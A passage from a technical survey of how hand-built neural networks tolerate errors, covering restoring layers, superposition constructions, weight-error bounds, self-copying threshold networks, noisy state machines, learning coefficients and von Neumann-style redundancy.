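A steeper function has wider safe bands. If its slope is a instead of 2, it removes errors of up to 1/2 − 1/(2a), which is 1/3 for a slope of 3 and 0.49 for a slope of 50. This limit always stays below 1/2, because a ReLU network's output cannot jump from 0 to 1. Larger slopes also magnify errors in values that fall between the safe bands.

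### Restoring features that share neurons

A layer in superposition has too few neurons to restore each feature separately, so it has to clean up the neurons' values instead.

Adler and Shavit do this between the layers of their construction. They first compute y = ReLU(x − 1/4) for each stored value x, and then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). This is the same function as R, but it uses one neuron in each of two layers instead of two neurons in one layer. It sends values up to 1/4 to exactly 0 and values from 3/4 upwards to exactly 1. Values in between are not fully restored (0.4 becomes 0.3, for example), although Adler and Shavit describe the function as sending everything below 1/2 to 0 and everything else to 1.

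This does not harm their networks, because they make each layer wide enough to keep the noise on each stored value below 1/4. In their simplest example, a network that rearranges m features, the noise is proportional to m log²m/n², where n is the number of neurons. A width proportional to √m log m therefore keeps the noise constant, and a larger constant factor in the width makes the noise as small as necessary. If two active features use the same neuron, its value is 2 and the restoring step reduces it to 1. Both features remain readable, because each is read by averaging over neurons that should all be 1.

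Hänni and colleagues designed an error-correction layer that gives every feature a new code. A single matrix reads each feature from the old code and adds the result to a small random set of new values, with a random sign for each. The layer then rounds each new value to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. The rounding function uses eight ReLU neurons per value to form a staircase with four steps. Each step has a slope of 3, so the function removes errors of up to 1/3.

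The staircase goes up to 2 because two active features may write to the same value. If three or more do, the rounding can cut off part of the sum. Hänni and colleagues make this rare by keeping the codes small. With d values and at most s active features, each feature writes to about √(d/s) values. For d = 10,000 and s = 4, this is about 50 values, and two features share 0.25 values on average.

The layer works only if the incoming errors are small. Each new value is a sum of contributions from about m/√(sd) features, most of them inactive. Their errors have random signs, so the total error grows with the square root of the number of features in the sum. With a million features, each sum includes 5,000 of them, and errors of size ε add up to about 71ε, which must stay below 1/3.

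For a fixed s, the largest incoming error the layer can correct is thus of order d^(1/4)/√m. The layer's output still has an error of order 1/√d, because the new codes overlap. To correct errors at every layer, this output error must be small enough for the next layer to correct, which requires m to be at most about d^(3/2). This bound explains the width of m^(2/3) in Hänni and colleagues' deep networks.

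Their theorem covers circuits with m gates per layer and a depth L that is at most polynomial in m. It applies to inputs for which at most s values are 1 at every layer of the circuit. For all but a negligible fraction of these inputs, a network of depth 2L and width about m^(2/3)s², ignoring logarithmic factors, computes the circuit to within a small error. Half of the network's layers compute ANDs of pairs with the single-layer method, and the other half correct errors. The limit on active values is restrictive for the inner layers, because if five out of 1,000 features are active, a layer of NOT gates makes 995 of them active.

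The theorem is also asymptotic, and a rough calculation suggests that the layers must be wide before it helps. With d = 10,000 and s = 4, the output error is typically about 0.02. For a million features, this would put noise of about 1.4 on each value in the next correction layer, over four times the tolerance. Nearly all values would round correctly if the noise were a third of the tolerance, but that would limit the layer to about 6,200 features, fewer than its 10,000 values. With this choice of codes, the layer can hold more features than values only if d is above roughly 26,000. The AND layers would also add errors.

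### Whole circuits in superposition

Whole networks can share neurons too. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a framework for compressing many small networks, or circuits, into one large network. The small networks can do any task, as long as only a few are active on any given input. The framework represents each neuron of a small network with several neurons in the large one, and averages over them to recover its value. Apollo Research concluded that the number of circuits that fit is proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to the large network's number of weights rather than its number of neurons.

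In 2025, one of the framework's developers and a new co-author found that its error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers. The calculation included the interference from active circuits in each layer but left out the effect of inactive circuits, whose weights remain in the network and act on any error that reaches them.

If a large network with N neurons per layer holds T circuits with c neurons per layer each, and nothing suppresses the errors, they grow by a factor of about √(Tc/N) per layer. Superposition means that Tc is larger than N, so this factor is above 1. With 557 circuits of four neurons per layer in a network 1,000 neurons wide, the factor is about 1.5, and the error grows about 55-fold over ten layers.

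The corrected construction uses the flat part of the ReLU to stop this growth. Every circuit must tolerate some noise while inactive, so that a small error leaves all its neurons at 0. Each small neuron has S copies, and two different circuits share at most one of them. A single active circuit can therefore shift an inactive one by at most 1/S of its signal. The construction also reassigns the copies at every layer, because errors would grow much faster if the same circuits kept sharing neurons.

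Errors then travel in two steps. An active circuit leaks into the inactive circuits with which it shares neurons. In the next layer, the weights of those inactive circuits carry the leaked signal back into active circuits through other shared neurons. If z circuits are active, the typical errors are, apart from constant factors:

| Layer | Inactive circuits | Active circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(zc/N) | √((z − 1)c/N) |
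| l, from 2 onwards | √(zc/N) | √((l − 1)zT) × c/N |

In the network with 557 circuits, when one circuit is active and the constants are 1, the error in an inactive circuit is about 0.06 in every layer. The active circuit's error grows from zero in layer 1 to about 0.09 in layer 2 and about 0.19 in layer 5. An experiment with only one layer of computation therefore doesn't include the largest source of error.

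The error in active circuits grows only with the square root of the depth, because errors from different layers are independent and partly cancel. To keep even the largest errors small, the number of circuits can be at most about N²/(z²c²), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The original conclusion therefore still holds for a fixed number of active circuits, because each layer has roughly N² weights.

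### A test with rotating vectors

The same two researchers, with others, tested the corrected construction by setting the weights of a large network by hand. Each circuit rotates its own two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle in every layer when its on-indicator, a bit that marks the circuit as active, is 1. An unconditional rotation would not work, because it has no flat region and passes on every error in full.

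If r is a coordinate of the rotated vector and α is the on-indicator, the circuit computes

new coordinate = ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α

When α is 1, the result is r, since r is never below −1. When α is 0, a small error in r has no effect. In every layer the circuit also replaces α with R(α), which removes errors of up to 1/4. Each circuit needs four neurons per layer, two for the vector and two for the on-indicator.

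With 557 circuits and 1,000 neurons, the errors soon became large. The researchers compared them with the error from always guessing the average vector:

| Active circuits | Average error better than guessing | Every circuit better than guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First four rotations | First two rotations |
| 2 | First three | First only |
| 3 | First three | None |

The on-indicators explain much of this. Each small neuron had six copies, so sharing one copy with an active circuit raises an inactive circuit's on-indicator from 0 to 1/6, and R removes the error. Sharing neurons with two active circuits raises it to 1/3, which is outside the safe band. Inactive circuits then begin to switch on and pass errors to other circuits, which the researchers called a seizure. Their formulas predicted small errors well but increasingly underestimated errors once neurons that should have been off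 became active.

According to one of the researchers, the formulas work when T(c/N)² is below about 0.004. The network with 557 circuits exceeded this limit, with a value of 0.009. With 1,000 neurons, the limit allows only 250 circuits, the same number that would fit if each had four neurons to itself. If the same limit holds for 10,000 neurons, it allows 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit separately. The test supports the construction's error formulas within their range, but it does not demonstrate a useful reduction in neurons at a size the researchers could run.

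More restoring layers could keep the on-indicators accurate for longer. They would not help the vectors, because restoration requires a list of correct values and a vector can point in any direction. The researchers note that restoration would become possible if the vectors were limited to a fixed set of angles. Any construction that stores real numbers, such as an approximate multiplication, has the same limitation.

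### Inputs that are not bits

If an input is not exactly 0 or 1, its distance from the correct bit is the error at layer zero, e₀ in the recursion. A restoring layer at the start removes this error if it comes from a slightly inaccurate sensor or an earlier network. In the 32-bit adder, restoring all 64 input bits takes 128 neurons, and every column is then exact.

An attacker can choose much worse inputs. In *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026), Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues study how to give a network a cryptographic function, such as decrypting its input or checking that the input is authorised. Cryptographic methods are designed for bits, but a neural network accepts any real number. Block ciphers, for example, scramble blocks of bits with a secret key. According to the abstract of *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2025 Real World Crypto talk on this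 work, an attacker can break the natural network versions of these ciphers in linear time.

A simple example shows how a non-Boolean input can reveal a key. Ciphers often begin by computing the XOR of each input bit x with a key bit k. If the key is built into the weights, the network computes ReLU(x + k) − 2 ReLU(x + k − 1). An attacker can compare the effects of x = 0 and x = −0.1:

| Key bit | Output for x = 0 | Output for x = −0.1 |
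|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The change in the input affects the result only if the key bit is 1. If the later layers pass this change on, the attacker can learn the key bit by checking whether the final output changes, and can repeat the test for every other key bit.

Restoring the inputs blocks this attack, since −0.1 becomes 0. But an input of 0.3 becomes 0.1, which is still not a bit. No choice of weights avoids this, because a continuous function that outputs both 0 and 1 must also output every value in between.

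A secure network therefore has to make its output useless whenever a restored input is neither 0 nor 1. One way is to compute a penalty for each input, using four ReLU neurons. The penalty is 1 when the input is between 1/4 and 3/4, 0 when it is below 1/8 or above 7/8, and changes linearly in between. The network adds up the penalties, passes the total P unchanged through the cipher's layers, and replaces each output y with ReLU(y − P).

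If any restored input is not a bit, P is at least 1 and all the outputs are 0, provided that the gates keep their values between 0 and 1. If P is between 0 and 1, all the restored inputs are exact bits, so the attacker sees only a reduced version of the correct output and could have obtained the same information with ordinary bits. Gerault and colleagues have their own protection mechanism, which users can switch on or off in the code published as IACR's *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026). The code implements the widely used cipher AES as a neural network.

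## How far the weights can move before the function changes

Restoring layers deal with errors in the values that pass through a network, but the weights can also be wrong. How far off they can be before the function changes depends mainly on the type of gate and its number of inputs.

### A worst-case rule for threshold gates

Take a threshold gate with k inputs, each 0 or 1, and a margin of 1/2. Suppose each weight moves by at most e and the bias by at most h. Only the weights on inputs that are 1 affect the pre-activation, and there are at most k of them. The pre-activation therefore changes by at most ke + h, and the gate's output stays the same if

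ke + h < 1/2

If every gate in a circuit meets this condition, the whole circuit still computes the same function. The first layer receives exact bits, so it outputs the correct bits. The second layer then also receives exact bits, and the same argument applies to every later layer, so no error passes from one layer to the next, however deep the circuit is.

With exact biases, the limit on each weight's error is 1/(2k). An AND gate with k inputs can fail at exactly this limit, because its pre-activation is 0.5 when all its inputs are 1, and lowering each weight by 1/(2k) brings it down to 0. An OR gate works as long as each weight's error is below 1/2, however many inputs it has. When j of its inputs are 1, its pre-activation is j − 0.5, so each input that contributes an error also adds 1 to the sum.

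Splitting a large AND gate into smaller ones improves its tolerance. The limit on how far each weight can move is 1/32 for a 16-input AND and 1/4 for a tree of 15 two-input ANDs, but the tree takes four layers instead of one.

### Random errors partly cancel

The worst case requires all the errors in a gate to push in the same direction, which is unlikely if they are random. Suppose the biases are exact and every weight has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. For a given input to the circuit, the errors on a gate's active inputs add up to a Gaussian with standard deviation at most σ√k. The probability that this total exceeds 1/2 in absolute value is at most exp(−1/(8σ²k)).

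The first gate to fail must have received correct bits, so it is enough to add up this probability over all G gates:

probability of any failure ≤ G × exp(−1/(8σ²k))

For 10,000 gates with 16 inputs each and σ = 0.02, this is about 3 in 100,000. Roughly 12% of the weights in such a circuit are off by more than the worst-case limit of 1/32, but the errors in any one gate rarely add up to 1/2.

| Inputs per gate | Worst-case limit per weight | σ that keeps the risk for 10,000 gates at 1 in 1,000 |
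|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.062 |
| 16 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| 256 | 0.0020 | 0.0055 |

As k grows, the worst-case limit shrinks as 1/k, but the tolerable σ shrinks only as 1/√k. For two-input gates, σ must be well below the worst-case limit, because a few of the 20,000 Gaussian errors will be several standard deviations in size.

This bound applies to a single run of the circuit. If the noise changes from run to run, the risk over many runs is at most the bound times the number of runs. If the errors are fixed, a builder may want the circuit to be right on every input at once, and the bound then has to cover every combination of bits that a gate can receive. For a 16-input AND, only 17 combinations matter in practice, the one where every input is 1 and the 16 where exactly one input is 0, because the others have a larger margin. Including all 17 raises the risk for 10,000 AND gates to about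 9 in 100,000.

### Weights that should be zero

A layer's weight matrix also has a zero for every pair of neurons that the design leaves unconnected. If those zeros change too, a neuron receives a small input from every active neuron in the layer below.

In a wide layer, most of the error in a gate's pre-activation can come from weights that should be zero. Suppose a two-input gate reads from a layer of 1,000 neurons, half of which output 1, and every weight has a random error with σ = 0.02. The weights on the gate's two real inputs add an error with a standard deviation of at most about 0.03, while the weights that should be zero add one of about 0.45. A gate whose pre-activation is 0.5 from its switching point then fails about 13% of the time. A builder can avoid this by storing only the nonzero weights, or by keeping the zeros fixed during any further training.

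Norton proves a rule with separate limits for the two kinds of weight. Let the nonzero weights be off by at most e, the zero weights by at most g and the biases by at most h. A neuron with k connections to a layer of n neurons is safe if

ke + (n − k)g + h < 1/2

In Norton's small computer, the widest layer has 8,210 neurons. If only the zero weights have errors, the rule guarantees correct behaviour in every state for errors below 0.00006. The earlier limit of 1/512 for the nonzero weights is 32 times larger.

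Both limits are conservative, because only active inputs (those equal to 1) contribute an error. During the first 10,000 steps of one program, no neuron had more than 8 active inputs with nonzero weights or more than 349 with zero weights. This raises the guaranteed limits for those steps to 1/16 for nonzero weights and 0.0014 for zero weights. In simulations with uniformly random errors, the computer ran these steps correctly with errors of up to 1/16 in the nonzero weights or 0.0039 in the zero weights.

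The limit of 1/512 comes from the 256-input neurons, but these and all other neurons with more than eight inputs are OR gates. OR gates tolerate errors of just under 1/2, so the actual limit for the nonzero weights is 1/16 in every state.

### Larger weights

Scaling up all the weights and biases raises the margin in proportion, which helps against errors of a fixed size but not on hardware whose errors are proportional to the weights. If every weight and bias can be off by a fraction r of its own size, an AND gate with k inputs works only if r is below 1/(4k − 1), whatever the scale. This limit is 14% for two inputs and 1.6% for 16.

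Gates with very unequal weights are far more fragile. The single threshold gate that compares two 64-bit numbers has a weight of 2⁶³, and an error of 1/2 in that weight, about one part in 2 × 10¹⁹, can change the answer. The three-layer circuit for the same comparison uses only weights of 1 and −1 and tolerates errors of just under 1/4 in all of them. Some of its gates have 127 inputs, but like the OR gate, they move further from their switching point as more inputs become active.

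### ReLU gates have no safe zone

A ReLU gate passes on weight errors, however small. For example, if one weight of the AND gate ReLU(x + y − 1) is 0.01 too high, the gate returns 1.01 when both inputs are 1. When only the input with the faulty weight is 1, the correct pre-activation is 0, so the gate returns 0.01 instead of 0.

These errors can build up even in neurons that only copy a bit. If each copying neuron has a weight of 0.99 instead of 1, a bit that starts as 1 drops below 0.5 after 69 layers and rounds to the wrong value.

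Restoring gates prevent this build-up, although their outputs are no longer exact. In a tree of the two-neuron AND gates R(x + y − 1), suppose every incoming weight, outgoing weight and bias is off by at most 0.01. A bit that should be 0 is still exactly 0, because both neurons stay off. A bit that should be 1 is within 0.1 of 1. The next gate can tolerate an input error of that size, so the error stays below 0.1 at any depth.

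### Networks that copy their own weights

Exactness is especially important when a network makes copies of itself, because each copy inherits the errors of the one before. Norton designed threshold networks that copy themselves. A fixed network holds a second network in its state as a list of records. Each record gives one neuron's two weights, its bias, and the addresses of the bits it reads and writes. The fixed network runs the second network by evaluating one record per step.

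The stored network reads a description of itself, uses it to write a new list of records, copies the description and passes control to the new network. The smallest version has 143 records. Norton also stored the small computer in this form, which takes 36,080 records and about 96 billion steps per copy.

Norton's margin of 1/2 on every pre-activation applies here too. If the errors stay below 1/2, every copy is identical to the original through any number of generations. This limit cannot be raised, because some pre-activations are exactly 1/2 from the switching point. Errors in the fixed network's own weights don't affect the copies either, if they are small enough to satisfy the rule for weight errors. The copied weights are bits in the network's state, so each one is either right or wrong.

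The guarantee for random noise is probabilistic. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to every pre-activation, the stored computer copies itself exactly with a probability above 99.9%, even though copying takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ single-neuron evaluations.

Norton's bound for noise on the weights themselves is similar to the formula above, but it counts only a neuron's active inputs. When run directly, the computer takes 1.7 million steps to output its own weights. By this bound, if the nonzero weights have fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.022 at every step, the chance of any error in the whole run is below 1 in 10,000.

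### Keeping a state over many steps

Errors in a recurrent network can build up over time as well as over layers, because the network feeds its state back into itself. Threshold gates prevent this buildup because each step begins with exact bits. Smooth neurons never output exact bits, so they need another way to keep their state.

A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Omlin and Giles proved in 1996 that a recurrent network of sigmoid neurons, whose outputs rise smoothly from 0 to 1, can run any finite automaton on strings of any length if its weights are large enough.

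One neuron is enough to show why large weights help. Let it feed its output x back to itself, so that the next output is

1/(1 + exp(−(Hx − H/2)))

If H is 4 or less, the output drifts to 1/2 from any starting value, and the neuron loses its stored bit. If H is 8, the output settles near 0.98 or 0.02, depending on which side of 1/2 it started on. Each step pulls the output back towards that value, which removes small errors.

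With the bias fixed at −4, this memory neuron still keeps a 1 if its feedback weight is 15% too low, but not if it is 20% too low. Doubling the intended weight and bias lets it keep the 1 despite a 20% error. Larger weights improve the relative tolerance here, unlike in a threshold gate, because they make the sigmoid steeper and so more like a threshold.

### Two state machines with noisy weights

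Rutishauser and Douglas (2008), in *State dependent computation using coupled recurrent networks*, built finite automata from non-saturating neurons, whose outputs have no upper limit. Each state is a pair of neurons that excite each other, one from each of the network's two groups. An inhibitory neuron in each group suppresses all but the most active neurons. Separate transition neurons switch the network to a new state when a particular symbol arrives while it is in a particular state.

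Networks built to run random automata of up to 40 states were tested on 100 random strings per automaton and processed all of them correctly. Noise was then added to every weight and redrawn many times during each run. A network that only had to hold a state never failed at noise levels of up to 30% of each weight. A network running a four-state automaton, which also had to switch between states, tolerated about 10%.

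The noise test of the full automaton used strings of only four symbols, so it gives little direct evidence about whether errors build up over time. The automaton processed strings of up to 30 symbols as reliably as short ones, but without added noise. Rutishauser and Douglas argue that errors do not accumulate because the network restores its state after every symbol. They also claim that earlier networks of saturating neurons cannot process long strings because they lack this restoration, but Omlin and Giles proved that networks of saturating neurons can do so if the weights are large enough.

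Rutishauser and Douglas did not test errors that stay fixed, which may be more harmful than noise that changes quickly. Their formula gives a stored state an activity of 5 when the self-excitation weight is 1.3. If this weight were permanently 10% too high for both neurons in the pair, the formula would give about 14, and at about 15% it would no longer give a finite value. Noise that changes quickly can exceed such limits briefly and still average out.

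In *Vector Symbolic Finite State Machines in Attractor Neural Networks*, Cotteret, Greatorex and colleagues (2022) tested fixed errors. Their network represents each state as a random pattern across 10,000 neurons, each of which outputs 1 or −1. The weights make every stored pattern stable, so the network returns to the nearest pattern after a disturbance. Extra terms in the weights move it from one pattern to another when the network receives a particular input.

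The test automaton had eight states and 16 transitions. Cotteret and colleagues first replaced every weight with 1 or −1, depending on its sign, and then added Gaussian noise once:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | Correct transitions, no visible loss |
| 5 | Correct transitions, slightly inaccurate patterns |
| Above 5 | Failure |

At a noise level of 2, a weight that reads exactly 1 has a 38% chance of having been −1.

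The network can tolerate this because each neuron adds up 10,000 inputs. By a rough calculation, the useful signal in each sum is about 1,000. Noise of standard deviation 5 on every weight adds an error of only about 500, because the separate errors mostly cancel. About 2% of the neurons then have the wrong sign, which is consistent with the slightly inaccurate patterns. This tolerance requires redundancy, and the network uses about 100 million weights for an automaton with eight states. The test followed only one sequence of inputs, so it shows that such tolerance is possible but not how often the network would fail.

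### How much nearby weight space computes the same function

The limits so far give the distance the weights can safely move in the worst direction. Another measure of robustness is the volume of nearby weight settings that compute nearly the same function. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) relates this volume to how a program responds to errors in its code.

Each program is a Turing machine, and its code is the machine's table of rules. Each entry in the table becomes a probability distribution, so the simulator running the machine has some chance of misreading the entry at each lookup. An ordinary program is the point where all these error probabilities are 0. The loss is the average, over a set of inputs, of the squared probability of a wrong output.

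If misreading one entry is enough to change the output, and this happens with a small probability w, then the probability of a wrong output is proportional to w and the loss is proportional to w². If the output stays correct after any single misreading but not after two, the loss is proportional to w⁴, which stays close to 0 over a wider range of w.

The volume in which the loss is below some small ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means more nearby codes that work almost as well. With two error probabilities between 0 and 1, for example:

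| Loss | λ | Share of the square with a loss below 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 0.00008% |
| w₁² (the second error is harmless) | 1/2 | 0.1% |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 | 0.09% |

Murfet and Troiani prove that the patterns of misreadings that change the output determine the exact shape of the loss near the program. They also prove that if a program corrects every combination of up to C misreadings, and d different misreadings are possible, then

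λ ≤ d/(2(C + 1))

Without error correction, C is 0 and the bound is d/2, which holds for every program. In the table's last row, d is 2 and C is 1, so the bound is 1/2.

No program can correct every possible misreading, because an error in the last step leaves no time to fix it. The theorem's bound therefore applies only when the builder restricts misreadings to a chosen set. It does not limit λ for the full space of codes.

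The worked example is a machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A. Its table has six rules and 30 possible misreadings. When the machine runs for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters, 24 of the 30 misreadings never change the output if they occur alone. For those 24, the theorem gives λ ≤ 6, half the general bound. The loss is curved in only four of the 30 directions.

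Some of this flatness comes from the short test rather than error correction. Several of the harmless misreadings are in rules for blank squares, which the machine hardly uses on such short strings. Murfet and Troiani claim that typical programs are also flat in most directions, but they support this with examples, not a proof.

The learning coefficient λ can also lead Bayesian inference to favour one of two programs that compute the same function. Under the technical conditions of a theorem by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, the probability near a correct program shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−λ), where n is the number of examples. With a million examples, inference favours a program with λ = 1/2 by a factor of about 1,000 over an equally accurate one with λ = 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

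Troiani and Murfet (2026) connect λ to description length in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. Solomonoff induction assigns a probability to a sequence of data by summing over all the programs that could produce it, giving shorter programs more weight. The code length is the negative logarithm of this probability. For a broad class of computable statistical models, Troiani and Murfet prove that the code length for n data points is at most the model's prediction error on the data plus about λ log n. With a million data points, the second term is about 1,000 bits if λ is 50 and 200 bits if λ is 10. The code length may be lower, since another program may describe the same data more briefly.

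Murfet and Troiani prove their theorems about errors for Turing machine codes. They only hypothesize that the internal structure of neural networks shows up in the same way in the geometry around their weights.

A threshold gate with a margin of 1/2 computes the same function throughout a small region around its weights. The loss is 0 in that region, so λ is 0 for every such gate, and robust gates differ from fragile ones only in the size of the region. The ReLU AND gate has two weights and a bias. It is exact on 0/1 inputs whenever these three numbers add up to 1 and the bias is negative enough to cancel either weight alone, as with weights of 1.5 and a bias of −2. The exact solutions near the usual gate form part of a plane in three-dimensional weight space. The volume of weights with a squared error below ε therefore shrinks as √ε, so λ is 1/2, compared with 3/2 if all three numbers had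 to be exactly right.

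## Redundancy: reliable circuits from unreliable neurons

Margins and restoring layers do not help when a neuron itself outputs the wrong bit. Suppose every neuron does so with probability e each time it runs, independently of the others. If a chain of neurons only copies a bit forward, the bit is wrong after L layers with probability

(1 − (1 − 2e)ᴸ)/2

With e = 0.01, this is 43% after 100 layers, hardly better than a coin toss. To correct such errors, the network needs other copies of the bit to compare it with.

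### Voting with voters that also fail

In his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), von Neumann proposed running three copies of a network and combining their outputs with a majority gate. This gate is as unreliable as all the others.

Let each copy be wrong with probability p, independently. Two copies are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, so the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The voter's output is wrong if it works properly on a wrong majority or fails on a right one. Adding the two cases gives

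p′ = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

Three independent copies of this whole arrangement can feed another voter, and so on. If p starts at 0.1:

| Rounds of voting | Error with e = 0.01 | Error with e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.0374 | 0.217 |
| 2 | 0.0140 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 0.0106 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.0103 | 0.337 |
| Limit | 0.0103 | 0.5 |

The dividing line between the two outcomes is e = 1/6. To see why, write p as 1/2 − x, so that x measures how much better than a coin toss the copies are. The recursion becomes

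x′ = (1 − 2e)(1.5x − 2x³)

For small x, each round multiplies the advantage by 1.5(1 − 2e). This factor is above 1 only if e is below 1/6. Otherwise the advantage shrinks to nothing, however good the copies were at the start. Below 1/6, the error settles where x′ = x, which is at

p = ½ − ½√((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e)) ≈ e + 3e²

For e = 0.01, p is 0.0103. It can never fall below e, because the last voter fails that often whatever its inputs are.

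A useful network also has gates that compute something, and their errors add up. A three-input gate whose inputs are each wrong with probability q is wrong with probability up to e + 3q. Von Neumann put a round of voting between successive gates and found that this keeps errors from accumulating only if e is below 0.0073. With e = 0.0041, each output is wrong at most 2% of the time. More rounds of voting between gates would raise the 0.0073 limit, but not above 1/6.

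This redundancy takes too many gates to be practical. Each voter needs three copies of everything before it, so the number of gates roughly triples with every layer. A circuit of depth 20 would need about 3²⁰, or 3.5 billion, gates.

### Bundles of wires

Von Neumann's other construction, multiplexing, avoids this tripling. It carries each bit on a bundle of N wires, which counts as 1 if nearly all the wires carry 1 and as 0 if nearly none do. Each gate of the original circuit becomes N gates, one for each position in the bundle.

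Errors can still add up in such a step. In a majority of three five-wire bundles, for example, two bundles might have four wires at 1 and the third might have none. If the two faulty wires are in different positions, the output bundle has only three wires at 1.

A restoring stage of N majority gates therefore follows, with each gate reading three wires of the bundle. If the wrong wires are spread at random, their share follows the same recursion as before. With e = 0.01, a bundle with 10% of its wires wrong comes out with about 3.7% wrong. Each wire splits into three branches to supply the gates' three inputs, so the bundle stays at N wires. But a gate that read all three branches of one wire would receive the same error three times. Von Neumann scrambled the wires in a fixed order to prevent this. He did not construct a suitable order, but thought it plausible that most complicated ones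 would work.

The probability that a whole bundle goes wrong falls exponentially with N. For a circuit of G gates to work, that probability has to be well below 1/G, so N must grow in proportion to log G.

### What noise costs in size and depth

Every Boolean function can therefore be computed reliably by a noisy circuit that is larger than the noise-free one by at most a logarithmic factor. Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, showed that a constant factor is enough for "almost all" Boolean functions, in a certain sense.

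Parity is an exception. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis proved in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (1991) that computing the parity of n bits takes on the order of n log n noisy gates, compared with order n without noise. An earlier proof by Dobrushin and Ortyukov had gaps. The 1991 proof treats part of each gate's unreliability as wires that flip their bit with probability w. If an input bit enters the circuit on m wires, all m are wrong with probability wᵐ, and the circuit then receives the wrong value for that bit. A single wrong bit changes the parity, so n × wᵐ must be small, which requires m to grow with log n.

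The factor grows slowly. With two-input gates and e = 0.01, w can be 0.005. Computing the parity of a million bits with at most a 1% error then takes at least 3.5 wires per bit on average. That requires at least 1.7 million gates, compared with about a million in a noise-free tree of XOR gates.

Circuits must also be deeper to compute reliably despite noise. *Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Pippenger, 1988) proves this for formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. *Signal propagation and noisy circuits* (Evans and Schulman, 1999) gives a lower bound on depth for circuits in general by measuring how much information about an input survives the noise. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) works through the proof.

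A noisy gate passes on at most a share c = (1 − 2e)² of the information that its inputs carry about any one bit. This loss repeats at every gate, but a bit can also reach the output along many paths. If each gate has k inputs, a circuit of depth d has at most kᵈ paths from its inputs to its output. With n inputs, at least one of them has no more than kᵈ/n paths. If all paths have length d, the output contains at most (ck)ᵈ/n bits of information about that input. For an error probability of at most δ, it must contain at least Δ = 1 − h(δ), where h(δ) is the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability δ. Therefore

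d ≥ log(nΔ)/log(ck)

Without noise, a function that depends on a million bits needs at least 20 layers of two-input gates. With e = 0.05 and a final error of at most 10%, it needs at least 28. Extra depth does not help if ck is 1 or less, which for two-input gates means that e is about 0.146 or more. This is because the output then contains at most 1/n bits of information about at least one of the n inputs, whatever the depth.

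The exact noise limits for formulas are known in several cases. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) gives them for gates with any odd number of inputs. The limit is von Neumann's 1/6 for three inputs and about 0.233 for five. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Evans and Pippenger, 1998) gives a limit of about 0.0886 for two-input NAND gates.

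These depth bounds say little about neural networks, because a neuron can read hundreds of inputs and log(ck) is then large. Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications*, instead treated a whole layer of threshold neurons as a single noisy channel. In a plain layered network, all the information has to pass through every layer. Their inequality implies that a layer of W neurons passes on at most a share

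1 − (4e(1 − e))ᵂ

With e = 0.1, a network of a thousand layers with five neurons per layer passes on at most 0.2% of the information in its input. With ten neurons per layer, the limit is 96%. The network's width therefore has to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of its depth.

Zhou and colleagues combined this result with known bounds on network size to obtain a minimum number of noisy neurons for functions such as parity. They conclude that depth and width trade off very differently in noisy networks than in noise-free ones, where narrow, deep designs such as the ripple-carry adder can save neurons. Because the inequality gives only an upper limit on the information that gets through, it does not show that ten neurons per layer would be enough for any particular calculation.

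### Neurons that vote as they compute

In Norton's threshold networks, each neuron has r copies, where r is odd, and every copy receives all r copies of each input with the original weight, so the network needs no separate voters. For r = 3, a two-input AND gate has six inputs of weight 1 and a bias of −4.5. Its pre-activation is 1.5 when both bits are 1 and −1.5 when only one is, so the margin is 1.5 instead of 0.5. One wrong copy among the inputs shifts the sum by 1, which leaves a margin of 0.5. The method takes r times as many neurons and r² times as many connections.

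How much the copies help depends on the kind of noise:

| Noise | Effect of r copies |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on every pre-activation | Same as dividing the noise by r |
| Fresh Gaussian noise on every nonzero weight at each step | Same as dividing the noise by √r |
| Wrong outputs with probability e | Errors become rarer only if e is below a threshold |
| The same fixed error in all copies of a weight | None |

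With enough copies of each neuron, a circuit can overcome Gaussian noise of any size. In Norton's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the pre-activations stopped the small computer after it had output 143 bytes of its own description. With three copies of every neuron, it output the whole description at a standard deviation of 0.25. At 0.20, Norton's bound on the probability of any error in this run of 1.7 million steps is below one in a million.

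Larger weights and biases would give the same margin against this kind of noise without extra neurons, but Norton's weights are limited to −1, 0 and 1. Tolerating neurons that output the wrong value does require extra copies.

Copies protect against wrong outputs only up to some error rate, and the gates with the most inputs set that limit. With r copies of each input, an OR gate with k inputs receives kr bits. If the inputs should all be 0, the gate gives the wrong answer when more than r/2 of those bits have flipped. If each bit flips with probability e, kre of them flip on average. When e is above 1/(2k), this average exceeds r/2, so adding copies makes the wrong answer more likely.

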